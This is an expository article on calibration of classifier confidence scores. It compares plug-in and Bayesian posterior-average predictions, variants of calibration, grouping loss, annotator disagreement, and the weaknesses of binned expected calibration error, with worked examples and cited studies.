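# Confidence and calibration in frequentist and Bayesian classifiers

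## How a classifier produces a confidence score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a system that names the object in a photograph may have thousands. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every class and give the most probable class as their answer. Software often shows the user the probability of that class beside the answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that this probability is commonly called a confidence score.

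When a classifier reports a score of 90 percent, it should be right about nine times out of ten, but often it is not. Calibration is the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. An overconfident classifier reports scores above its accuracy, and an underconfident one reports scores below it. Frequentist and Bayesian classifiers can both be miscalibrated, partly because of how they learn. Frequentist learning fits a single set of parameters to the data and predicts with that set. Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over many possible parameter settings and averages their predictions.

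### From logits to a confidence score

A probabilistic classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\phi$ here. A neural network may have billions of them. Given an input $x$, the classifier returns a probability $p(y \mid x, \phi)$ for each possible label $y$, and these probabilities sum to one. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, describes a typical classifier as one function that computes the probabilities, followed by another that picks a label from them.

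The probabilities come from cruder numbers. The last layer of a network computes one score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x, \phi) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger logit always gives a larger probability. In the simplest version, each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, with separate weights for each class. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies this version to a problem with 50 classes. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits.

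Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, give an example with four classes. A radio device with no licence of its own for a frequency band has to predict which of four channels is the best one to use. One predictor gives the channels probabilities of 90, 2, 5 and 3 percent. Another gives them 30, 20, 25 and 25 percent. The answer $\hat y$ and its confidence score are

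$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\, p(y \mid x, \phi), \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_{y}\, p(y \mid x, \phi),$$

so both predictors choose the first channel, one with a confidence of 90 percent and the other with 30. The device should probably treat them differently. A wrong guess means interference for the licensed users, and on a 30 percent prediction it may do better to stay silent.

The first predictor's probabilities come from logits of 3.81, 0, 0.92 and 0.41, and the second's from logits of 0.41, 0, 0.22 and 0.22. Adding the same constant to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. Multiplying all four by the same positive number doesn't change which channel is chosen, but it does change the confidence. For example, multiplying the second set by ten raises the first channel's score from 30 to about 75 percent. The softmax produces positive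 numbers that sum to one whatever the scale of the logits, so the classifier has to learn a scale in training that makes its scores match real frequencies.

### Training with the log loss

Training starts from a data set $D$ of inputs with known labels. The obvious thing to minimise would be the number of wrong answers, but that count moves in jumps as the parameters change, which gives a gradient-based optimiser nothing to follow. Most classifiers minimise the log loss instead (other names for it are cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood). For one example it is

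$$-\log p(y_{\text{true}} \mid x, \phi),$$

minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the first channel really is the best, the 90 percent predictor has a loss of 0.11 and the 30 percent predictor a loss of 1.20, using natural logarithms. If the second channel is the best, the losses are 3.91 and 1.61. Confidence pays when the answer is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong.

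Under this loss, a classifier does best on average by reporting the true probability. For an event that happens 70 percent of the time, always reporting 70 percent gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for reporting 90 percent and 0.69 for reporting 50 percent. Duarte and colleagues give the general result that, among all possible functions, the true conditional probability $p(y \mid x)$ has the lowest expected log loss. In a sense, then, the standard training method already favors accurate probabilities.

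However, the result concerns expected loss over the whole population and assumes that the model can represent any function. Training minimises the average loss over a finite sample, and a flexible model can lower that average by fitting accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. Training data are used to fit the model, validation data guide choices such as when to stop training, and test data, which must play no part in any decision about the model, measure how well it performs on new examples.

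A classifier's confidence score also depends on the mix of classes in its training data. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of signal and background events gives an event a 90 percent probability of being signal. Because the training classes were balanced, this corresponds to evidence favouring signal by nine to one. If only one event in a hundred is signal where the classifier is used, Bayes' theorem turns the same evidence into a probability of about 8 percent. The score can therefore be far off even if the classifier learned its training distribution perfectly. Anyone who knows both mixes can correct the score, but the mix where the classifier is used is often unknown.

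### One fitted model or an average over many

The log loss can also be interpreted in terms of likelihood, which the Bayesian approach builds on. The likelihood $p(D \mid \phi)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\phi$ assigns to all the training labels together. For independent examples, it is the product of the probabilities assigned to each label, so the sum of the log losses equals minus the logarithm of the likelihood. Minimising this sum therefore maximises the likelihood, and the parameters that do this, $\hat\phi$, are the maximum likelihood estimate.

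A Bayesian also states a prior $p(\phi)$, a distribution that expresses which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. Multiplying prior and likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

$$p(\phi \mid D) \propto p(\phi)\, p(D \mid \phi).$$

Parameter settings that explain the data well, and that the prior did not rule out, receive most of the weight. The two kinds of learning then predict the label of a new input $x$ as follows:

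$$\underbrace{p(y \mid x, \hat\phi)}_{\text{plug-in prediction}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi}_{\text{posterior average}}$$

The formula on the left uses the fitted parameters as if they were the true ones. The formula on the right averages the predicted probabilities over every possible setting of the parameters, weighted by the posterior. This is called Bayesian model averaging. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the idea to a 1774 memoir by Laplace. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) presents it as a refusal to "bet everything on one hypothesis", and adds that the difference between the two predictions depends on how sharply the posterior peaks. If the data narrow the parameters to a small range, averaging over that range changes the prediction little.

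Using a prior does not by itself make a prediction Bayesian in this sense. Many frequentist methods add a penalty on large parameter values to the training loss. Penalising the squared values has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so minimising the loss gives the most probable parameter setting under the posterior. A prediction from that single setting is still a plug-in prediction.

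The two formulas can give different results from the same posterior. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will fall ill, and the posterior gives equal probability to two values of the patient's logit, 1 and 5. The logistic function turns these into risks of 73 and 99 percent, which average 86 percent. Plugging in the middle logit, 3, gives 95 percent. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) explain in *Progression to the mean* that averaging over uncertain logits generally draws the predicted risk towards 50 percent because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends.

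They also argue that a doctor needs the posterior mean. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds a threshold set by the ratio between the benefit of a needed treatment and the harm of a needless one. Because the expected benefit rises linearly with the risk, the rule that maximises it depends only on whether the posterior mean exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, a doctor using the plug-in figure would treat this patient, but one using the posterior mean would not. The argument assumes that the posterior is sound.

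Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so a network's "Bayesian" confidence score is nearly always approximated in one of two ways. Practitioners either replace the posterior with a simpler distribution (variational inference) or sample parameter settings from it, at least approximately, and average their predictions (Monte Carlo methods). Cohen and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 sampled settings in an experiment on decoding radio symbols.

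### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide the uncertainty behind a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, for instance when labels contain noise or when identical-looking inputs belong to different classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, usually because there is too little data. More examples of the same sort reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, although, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. A plug-in prediction reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. The posterior average includes both kinds but does not separate them. For example, two models average to 50 percent for "yes" if each assigns it 50 percent, or if one assigns it 100 percent and the other 0 percent.

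The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than it sounds. *Position* (2025) considers the case in which only two models remain possible, each predicting a different outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then about as high as it can be if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds enough contradictions in the two-way view to propose replacing it. The terms are still useful as rough labels for noise in the outcome and ignorance about the parameters, but it seems unwise to rely on them for much more.

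### Accuracy, calibration and the "naive" reading

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it is tempting to suppose that an accurate classifier must also report sensible probabilities. It need not. Imagine that each of the four radio channels is the best one a quarter of the time. Four predictors, with invented figures, could then behave like this on test data:

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
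|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | right 90% of the time, reports 90% | right 90% of the time, reports 60% |
| **Inaccurate** | right 25% of the time, reports 25% | right 25% of the time, reports 90% |

The predictor at the bottom left ignores its input and gives every channel 25 percent. It is useless for choosing a channel, but its confidence is exactly right. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) similarly notes that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a model that always outputs the average frequency of "yes" is perfectly calibrated. The predictor at the top right is good but underconfident, so a cautious device would often stay silent when it could safely transmit. The one at the bottom right is the most harmful because it is usually wrong but still reports high confidence. Real classifiers can also be underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others. One of Cohen and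 colleagues' example predictors picks the best label for two different inputs, but with too little confidence on the first and too much on the second.

Accuracy is no guide here, so the scores themselves have to be compared with outcomes. Cohen and colleagues call methods that skip this step "naive". A naive method takes the reported probabilities at face value. For example, it might list the most probable labels until their probabilities add up to 90 percent, without checking against held-out data (labelled examples not used in fitting). By this definition, a posterior average is as naive as a plug-in prediction until someone compares it with outcomes.

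Statisticians use "naive" in an older, narrower sense. Tian and colleagues give it as another name for the plug-in method, which ignores the sampling error in the fitted parameters. Bayesian averaging is not naive in that sense. The wider sense is better for comparing the two kinds of learning because it applies the same standard to both. It also matches how experimental particle physicists work. According to Duarte and colleagues, they rarely take a classifier's output at face value. They use simulated events or control samples to measure how often the classifier accepts real signal and how often it accepts background, and then work with those rates.

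## What a reported probability of 80 percent claims

One dry day cannot show that a forecaster was wrong to give an 80 percent chance of rain, but a long record can. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast. For a classifier, the same condition is

$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value of $c$ that it reports. Take all the inputs on which the classifier is 80 percent confident, whichever labels it chose, and 80 percent of those answers should be right. The condition refers to the whole population of inputs, so a test set can only give an estimate of how nearly a classifier meets it.

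An ideal classifier would meet a harder standard than calibration, reporting how often each label occurs among cases with the same input $x$ rather than the same score. Panchenko (2021) points out in *Calibration of Classifiers* that calibrated probabilities are the best anyone could give after seeing only the classifier's output. They are useful, but inputs that share a score can differ in many other ways.

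### Four versions of calibration

The condition above is usually called confidence calibration. It pools all answers with the same score, which can hide large errors. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. For kind A, the classifier predicts disease 1 with 60 percent confidence and is right about 20 percent of the time. For kind B, it predicts disease 2, also with 60 percent confidence, and is always right. Overall it is right about 60 percent of the time, so it meets the condition, even though its confidence is far off for both diseases. A patient would want to know how often people given the same diagnosis with the same confidence turn out to have the disease.

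Researchers have therefore defined stricter versions. In the table, $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives class $k$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is its whole list of probabilities.

| Version | Condition | Cases it pools |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $\Pr(y = \hat y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$ | same confidence |
| Per predicted class | $\Pr(y = k \mid \hat y = k,\ \text{confidence} = c) = c$ | same answer and same confidence |
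| Class-wise | $\Pr(y = k \mid p_k = q) = q$ | same probability for class $k$, chosen or not |
| Whole vector | $\Pr(y = k \mid \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q}) = q_k$ | same probability for every class |

Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label calibration" for calibration within each predicted class, but they warn that some other papers use similar terms for plain confidence calibration.

Whole-vector calibration implies all the others, and per-predicted-class calibration implies confidence calibration. Class-wise calibration also covers the classes that the classifier did not choose, but it doesn't imply per-predicted-class calibration. The two agree above 50 percent, because a class with a probability that high must be the predicted one. Below 50 percent, a class can have the same probability on two inputs but be the predicted class on only one of them. Class-wise calibration groups these inputs together,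 so their errors can cancel.

A classifier can pass all three weaker tests and still fail the whole-vector one. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, construct a case with three classes. Their classifier reports six different lists of probabilities, all equally often:

| Reported for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% |
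| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |

The classifier's confidence is always 60 percent. When it answers class 1, it is right 70 percent of the time after one list and 50 percent after the other, which averages 60. The same is true for class 2, and answers of class 3 are right 60 percent of the time. The classifier also passes the class-wise test. For example, class 1 gets a probability of 10 percent in two of the lists, and its frequencies there, 0 and 20 percent, average 10. Yet the top row gives class 2 a probability of 10 percent, and class 2 never occurs after that list.

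Such errors can matter. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier is 90 percent sure that the road ahead is empty. The car may need to react differently depending on whether the other 10 percent is assigned to a person or an animal. But whole-vector calibration takes a lot of data to check, because few cases share the same full list of probabilities, and Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible with as few as four or five classes. For someone who acts only on the classifier's answer, the per-predicted-class version seems reasonable to ask for.

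Confidence calibration can make real networks look better calibrated than they are. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among answers with a confidence between 50 and 60 percent, the accuracy was very close to the average confidence of 54.5 percent. But within this range, the network was right only about 20 percent of the time when it chose one class and about 90 percent of the time when it chose another. Few images fall in this range, so the 20 and 90 percent figures are rough. Among the roughly 92 percent of answers with a confidence above 90 percent, confidence and accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point overall, but by about 5 points for one class.

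### Calibrated but wrong about everyone

Even a classifier with whole-vector calibration can make large errors about individual cases. Suppose a classifier gives every patient a 70 percent risk of a disease. Half of the patients have a true risk of 90 percent, and the other half have a true risk of 50 percent. Seventy percent of the patients fall ill, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is off by 20 percentage points for every patient.

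In squared terms the error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ in both groups. This 0.04 is the grouping loss, the loss that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, take the idea from earlier work by Kull and Flach and explain how it fits into the total error. Let $S$ be the reported probability of "yes", $C$ the actual frequency of "yes" among cases with that score, and $Q$ the true probability given the input. With the outcome $Y$ coded as 1 or 0, the expected squared error has three parts:

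$$\mathbb{E}(S-Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Q-Y)^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.17. The irreducible loss is above zero because even someone who knew both true risks could not tell which members of each group would fall ill. Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency of the outcome at that score, so it can remove only the calibration loss. The remaining loss, 0.21 here, is the refinement error.

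Calibration is such a loose requirement that most problems have infinitely many calibrated classifiers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it sorts inputs into groups by any rule and reports the label frequencies within each group. With a single group, it reports the same base rates for every input. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) similarly notes that a model can ignore parts of its input and still be well calibrated.

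The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes $Q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They divide answers with similar scores into regions according to the network's internal representation of the inputs, then compare accuracy across regions. Suppose that, at a score of 70 percent, a network is right 80 percent of the time in one region and 60 percent in another of equal size. The grouping loss at that score is then at least 0.01. The true loss may be higher because the method misses differences within a region. The method corrects for sampling noise and for the width of the score bins, both of which would inflate the estimate.

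They applied the method to image networks trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. One test set contained new photographs of the same kind. Another, ImageNet-R, contained 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes. They also tested BART, a language model, on judging whether a question belonged to a given topic. Some of the topics had appeared in its training and others were new.

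| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, new photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 |

A grouping loss of 0.036 corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points, nearly as large as in the example with two groups of patients. Recalibrating ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet-R reduced its calibration loss to 0.000, but the estimated grouping loss was still 0.039. On familiar data, the estimates were close to zero for almost every network. This is encouraging, but the estimates are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the true grouping loss was small. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) has since applied the same estimator to the confidence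 scores of language models.

Whether grouping loss does harm depends on the decision. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 40 percent, a uniform score of 70 percent leads to the same treatments as the true risks would. If the threshold is 60 percent, half of the patients get treatment that their true risk doesn't justify. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that a given amount of grouping loss does the most harm when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold. They also tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates by fitting a non-decreasing curve to the scores, led to better decisions than more elaborate recalibration methods. Methods that also use the input, such as retraining the network's last layer, improved decisions further. The estimated harm from grouping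 loss explained about half of the variation in this further improvement, while standard measures of calibration and performance explained at most a tenth.

### What kind of probability is it?

The example with two groups assumed that each patient has a true risk. Whether this makes sense depends on what kind of probability the score is meant to be, and people interpret such numbers very differently. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, recounts a survey in which passers-by in five cities explained what a 30 percent chance of rain meant. Some thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought 30 out of 100 clouds were black. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten days with weather conditions like today's.

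The meteorologists' version is a long-run frequency in a reference class, the group of cases used for comparison. Anyone can test such a claim by counting, as calibration does. The weak point is the choice of class. Dawid asks for the risk that Sam will die in the next 12 months. The answer may differ for men of his age, for smokers of his age, and for smokers of his age who exercise. Adding more detail doesn't settle the matter, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left. This reference-class problem can arise even with plenty of data. A student's results in other exams give one probability that he will fail statistics, other students' results in statistics give another, and neither is a mistake.

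People often overlook the step from a group's risk to an individual's. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. According to Dawid, the figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which gave "up to 87%" as the risk for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

Calibration deals with the reference-class problem by convention. As *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains, the comparison group for a case is all the cases with the same prediction. This makes the claim testable, but it doesn't make the group the right one for Sam. Two classifiers can both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree about every patient. One might distinguish the two groups of patients and report 90 and 50 percent, while the other reports 70 percent for everyone.

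A Bayesian can read the score as a degree of belief, which Dawid describes as the odds at which someone with particular information would be willing to bet. This reading applies naturally to one-off events because it needs no comparison group. A theorem of de Finetti's also links it to frequencies. Someone who thinks the order of a series of cases makes no difference must expect the frequency of the outcome to settle at some value. If they learned that value, they should adopt it as their probability for each case.

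The posterior average of a Bayesian classifier is a belief of this kind, conditional on its prior and likelihood. However, it is doubtful that anyone holds the beliefs that a prior over millions of network weights expresses, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong about the world. They are also subject to the same calibration test as any other forecast. Dawid proved in 1982 that consistent forecasters must be certain of their own long-run calibration, so poor calibration counts against their beliefs.

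On the most cautious reading, 80 percent is only a score until someone has compared the classifier's scores with outcomes. This seems right for a classifier that nobody has checked, because a softmax output looks like a set of probabilities whatever the logits are. It probably understates the score's value a little, though, since the log loss rewards accurate probabilities and a trained classifier's scores usually carry some information about its chance of being right. Once a classifier has passed the comparison, it seems right to read 80 percent as the frequency of correct predictions at that score among cases like those in the test.

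None of this gives Sam a single true risk, and Dawid denies that Sam has one. He writes that nobody should judge forecasts by their closeness to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" He proposes to start from the forecasts and test them against outcomes in increasingly demanding ways. The easiest test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. A harder one makes this comparison only among days with the same forecast, which is ordinary calibration. The hardest allows the comparison on any subset of days that someone could select using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

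This last test is strict enough to nearly determine the probabilities. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must converge in the long run. But this result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't determine the risk for one particular person, and no method is guaranteed to find forecasts that pass. The probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster with better instruments would give different probabilities, and on the days when the first forecaster reported 40 percent, the better-informed forecasts would vary but average 40 percent.

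The same applies to $Q$ in the definition of grouping loss. $Q$ is the frequency of the outcome given everything in the input, so it depends on what the input includes. If a blood test were added, the patients at 90 percent might turn out to be a mixture of people at 99 percent and people at 81 percent. Grouping loss therefore measures how much a classifier fails to use the information in its input. This makes sense even if Dawid is right that nobody has a risk independent of the information used to assess it.

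### When annotators disagree

The definition of calibration assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. In many datasets the "right" label is the majority vote of several human annotators, and sometimes the vote is close. Close votes are common in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, describe a hypothetical classifier that reports the exact share of annotators who would choose each label. If 60 percent would choose "follows", it predicts "follows" with 60 percent confidence. Its predictions always match the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent. By the usual definition it is therefore badly underconfident, even though the shares it reports are exact.

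They demonstrated this on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset of ambiguous sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25 percentage points for the classifier that reports the annotators' exact shares, and 14 points for RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on the task. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, reduced RoBERTa's gap to 3 points. But the scaled model still matched human opinion poorly. On average, 22 percentage points of its probability would have had to move to other labels to match the annotators' shares, compared with 26 before scaling.

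Baan and colleagues conclude that when people disagree, researchers should stop measuring calibration against majority labels and instead compare a classifier's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label on each example. This test is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it doesn't pool different inputs. It is possible only because repeated votes provide an estimate of $Q$, which is usually hidden.

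The usual definition may not be at fault, though. When annotators disagree, one score can't be the right probability both that the majority will choose a label and that a randomly chosen annotator will. Calibration makes sense for either event as long as everyone knows which one the score refers to. Anyone who calibrates on majority labels has chosen to predict the majority's choice, perhaps without noticing, but a user who wants to know how contested an answer is needs the probability for a randomly chosen annotator.

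*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) measured the downside of this choice for both images and text. The images came from CIFAR-10H, which has an average of 51 human labels per image for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The text came from two parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah used three network sizes on each of the three datasets, from 11 to 44 million parameters for images and from 66 to 340 million for text, and ran each of the nine combinations with three random seeds.

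For every network, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary data with a single label per example, and another to the share of annotators who chose each label on half of the test set. Dogah compared the two on the other half using the Brier score, here the squared difference between the reported probabilities and the annotators' shares. The temperature from single labels did worse in all nine combinations, by between 0.002 and 0.134. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text, where annotators disagree more. The temperature fitted to the annotators' shares was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, so the networks calibrated on single labels were too confident about what people would say. Isotonic regression gave the same pattern.

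The direction of this result is not surprising, since a temperature fitted to annotators' shares should do better when those shares are the standard. The size of the difference for text is harder to interpret. On ChaosNLI, the networks calibrated on single labels were also poorly calibrated to the majority labels, with average gaps of 9 to 24 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In five of the six text combinations, the temperature fitted to annotators' shares reduced this gap as well. Much of the difference may therefore come from ordinary miscalibration on unusually hard examples. Dogah also found that the difference grew with network size on one part of ChaosNLI, but size may not be the cause, because accuracy there fell from 75 percent for the smallest network to 53 percent for the largest.

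This objection applies less to Baan and colleagues' experiment, because the scaled RoBERTa was within 3 points of calibration to the majority labels, yet its probabilities were still far from the shares of annotators who chose each label. A model calibrated to majority labels can therefore give probabilities that don't match how much people disagree. But those shares are also frequencies in a reference class. Dogah notes that the annotators in both datasets were English speakers, and people elsewhere might divide differently over the same examples.

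## Measuring miscalibration

To check a confidence score, whichever event it refers to, a tester first groups the classifier's answers on held-out data by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. These comparisons are hard to condense into one number, and the most popular method can overestimate or underestimate miscalibration.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

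Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers on a test set, at three levels of confidence:

| Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above the diagonal, because the classifier is underconfident at 0.60, and the other two lie below it. Real classifiers seldom report the same score twice, so the tester divides the range of scores into intervals, called bins, and draws one bar per bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a version in which each bar's height is the average outcome in the bin, and a line marks the gap between that height and the average prediction.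 The bars don't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure, and it has since become the standard one. With $n$ answers sorted into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

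where confidence means the average score in the bin. If each level in the example has its own bin, ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.09$. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

Comparing the average confidence, 0.835, with the overall accuracy, 0.765, would be simpler, but the difference is only 0.07 because the underconfidence at 0.60 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values, but it loses the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the direction by splitting ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, which contribute 0.08 and 0.01 in the example.

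### Why the binned estimate misleads

A perfectly calibrated classifier almost never has a measured ECE of zero. If 100 answers each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the number right varies around 80 with a standard deviation of 4. The expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is therefore about 0.03 by chance alone. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, these chance gaps don't average out across bins. If 10,000 such answers are split equally into 100 bins, the measured ECE will be about 0.03, and with 1,000 bins of ten answers each it will be about 0.10. Chance inflates the maximum calibration error even more. With ten bins of 100 answers each, the largest chance gap averages more than 0.07.

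Fewer, wider bins reduce this noise but hide real errors. Suppose that half of the answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.91, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.79. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, although every score is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any set of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

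Kumar and colleagues found signs that binning understates calibration error in practice. They recalibrated VGG16, an image network with 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and measured its error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. The measure was the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. With 15 bins, the usual number, the error came to about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice that. More bins also make the estimate noisier, but Kumar and colleagues judged the increase in measured error to be statistically significant.

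The tester also has to choose the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores, and equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Modern networks, such as the ResNet-50 that Gupta and Ramdas tested, often give most of their answers with a confidence above 90 percent, so most of the data would fall into the last of ten equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins divide this range more finely and keep the noise similar in every bin. However, a bin in the sparse low-confidence region may be very wide, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

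For the squared version of the error, a tester can subtract most of the noise. Kumar and colleagues take an estimator from meteorology:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(s_m - a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}\right],$$

where bin $m$ has $n_m$ answers with confidence $s_m$ and measured accuracy $a_m$. In the calibrated bin of 100 answers, the squared gap averages 0.0016 and so does the correction, so the bin contributes nothing on average. In the three-level example, the correction lowers the squared error only from 0.0085 to 0.0079, because the bins are large and the gaps are real. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for a good estimate grows with the number of bins for the ordinary estimator, but only with its square root for the corrected one. The correction removes noise, though, and cannot recover errors that have cancelled within a bin.

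### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. Suppose the outcome is always "no" for half of the cases and always "yes" for the other half. A predictor that always gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated. If its output changes to 49.9 percent for the "no" cases and 50.1 percent for the "yes" cases, every prediction is slightly closer to the truth, but the exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width bins, an odd number of bins puts both scores in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0, while an even number separates them and gives 0.499.

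The example comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, who also point to two studies in which the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. They propose a different starting point. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would turn the predictor $f$ into a perfectly calibrated one:

$$\text{distance}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|.$$

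For the slightly altered predictor it is at most 0.001, which fits the intuition that almost nothing has gone wrong.

Scores and labels alone do not determine this distance, because it depends on which calibrated predictors exist, and therefore on the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues construct pairs of problems with identical scores and labels in which the true distance is of order $\alpha$ in one and $\alpha^2$ in the other. The same test results could therefore come from a distance of 0.1 or 0.01, up to constant factors. Restricting $g$ to relabellings of the classifier's scores gives an upper bound that depends only on scores and labels, but estimating this bound can require many examples. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a proof that the number of examples needed to tell whether the bound is of order $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon^2$ grows with the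 square root of the number of possible inputs.

Some measures come as close to the true distance as this limit allows. The simplest way to fix binned ECE is to add the width of the widest bin. Sampling noise aside, the sum is never below the true distance. In the three-level example, ten equal-width bins would give an upper bound of $0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19$. This bound is loose, but binned ECE alone does not provide an upper bound.

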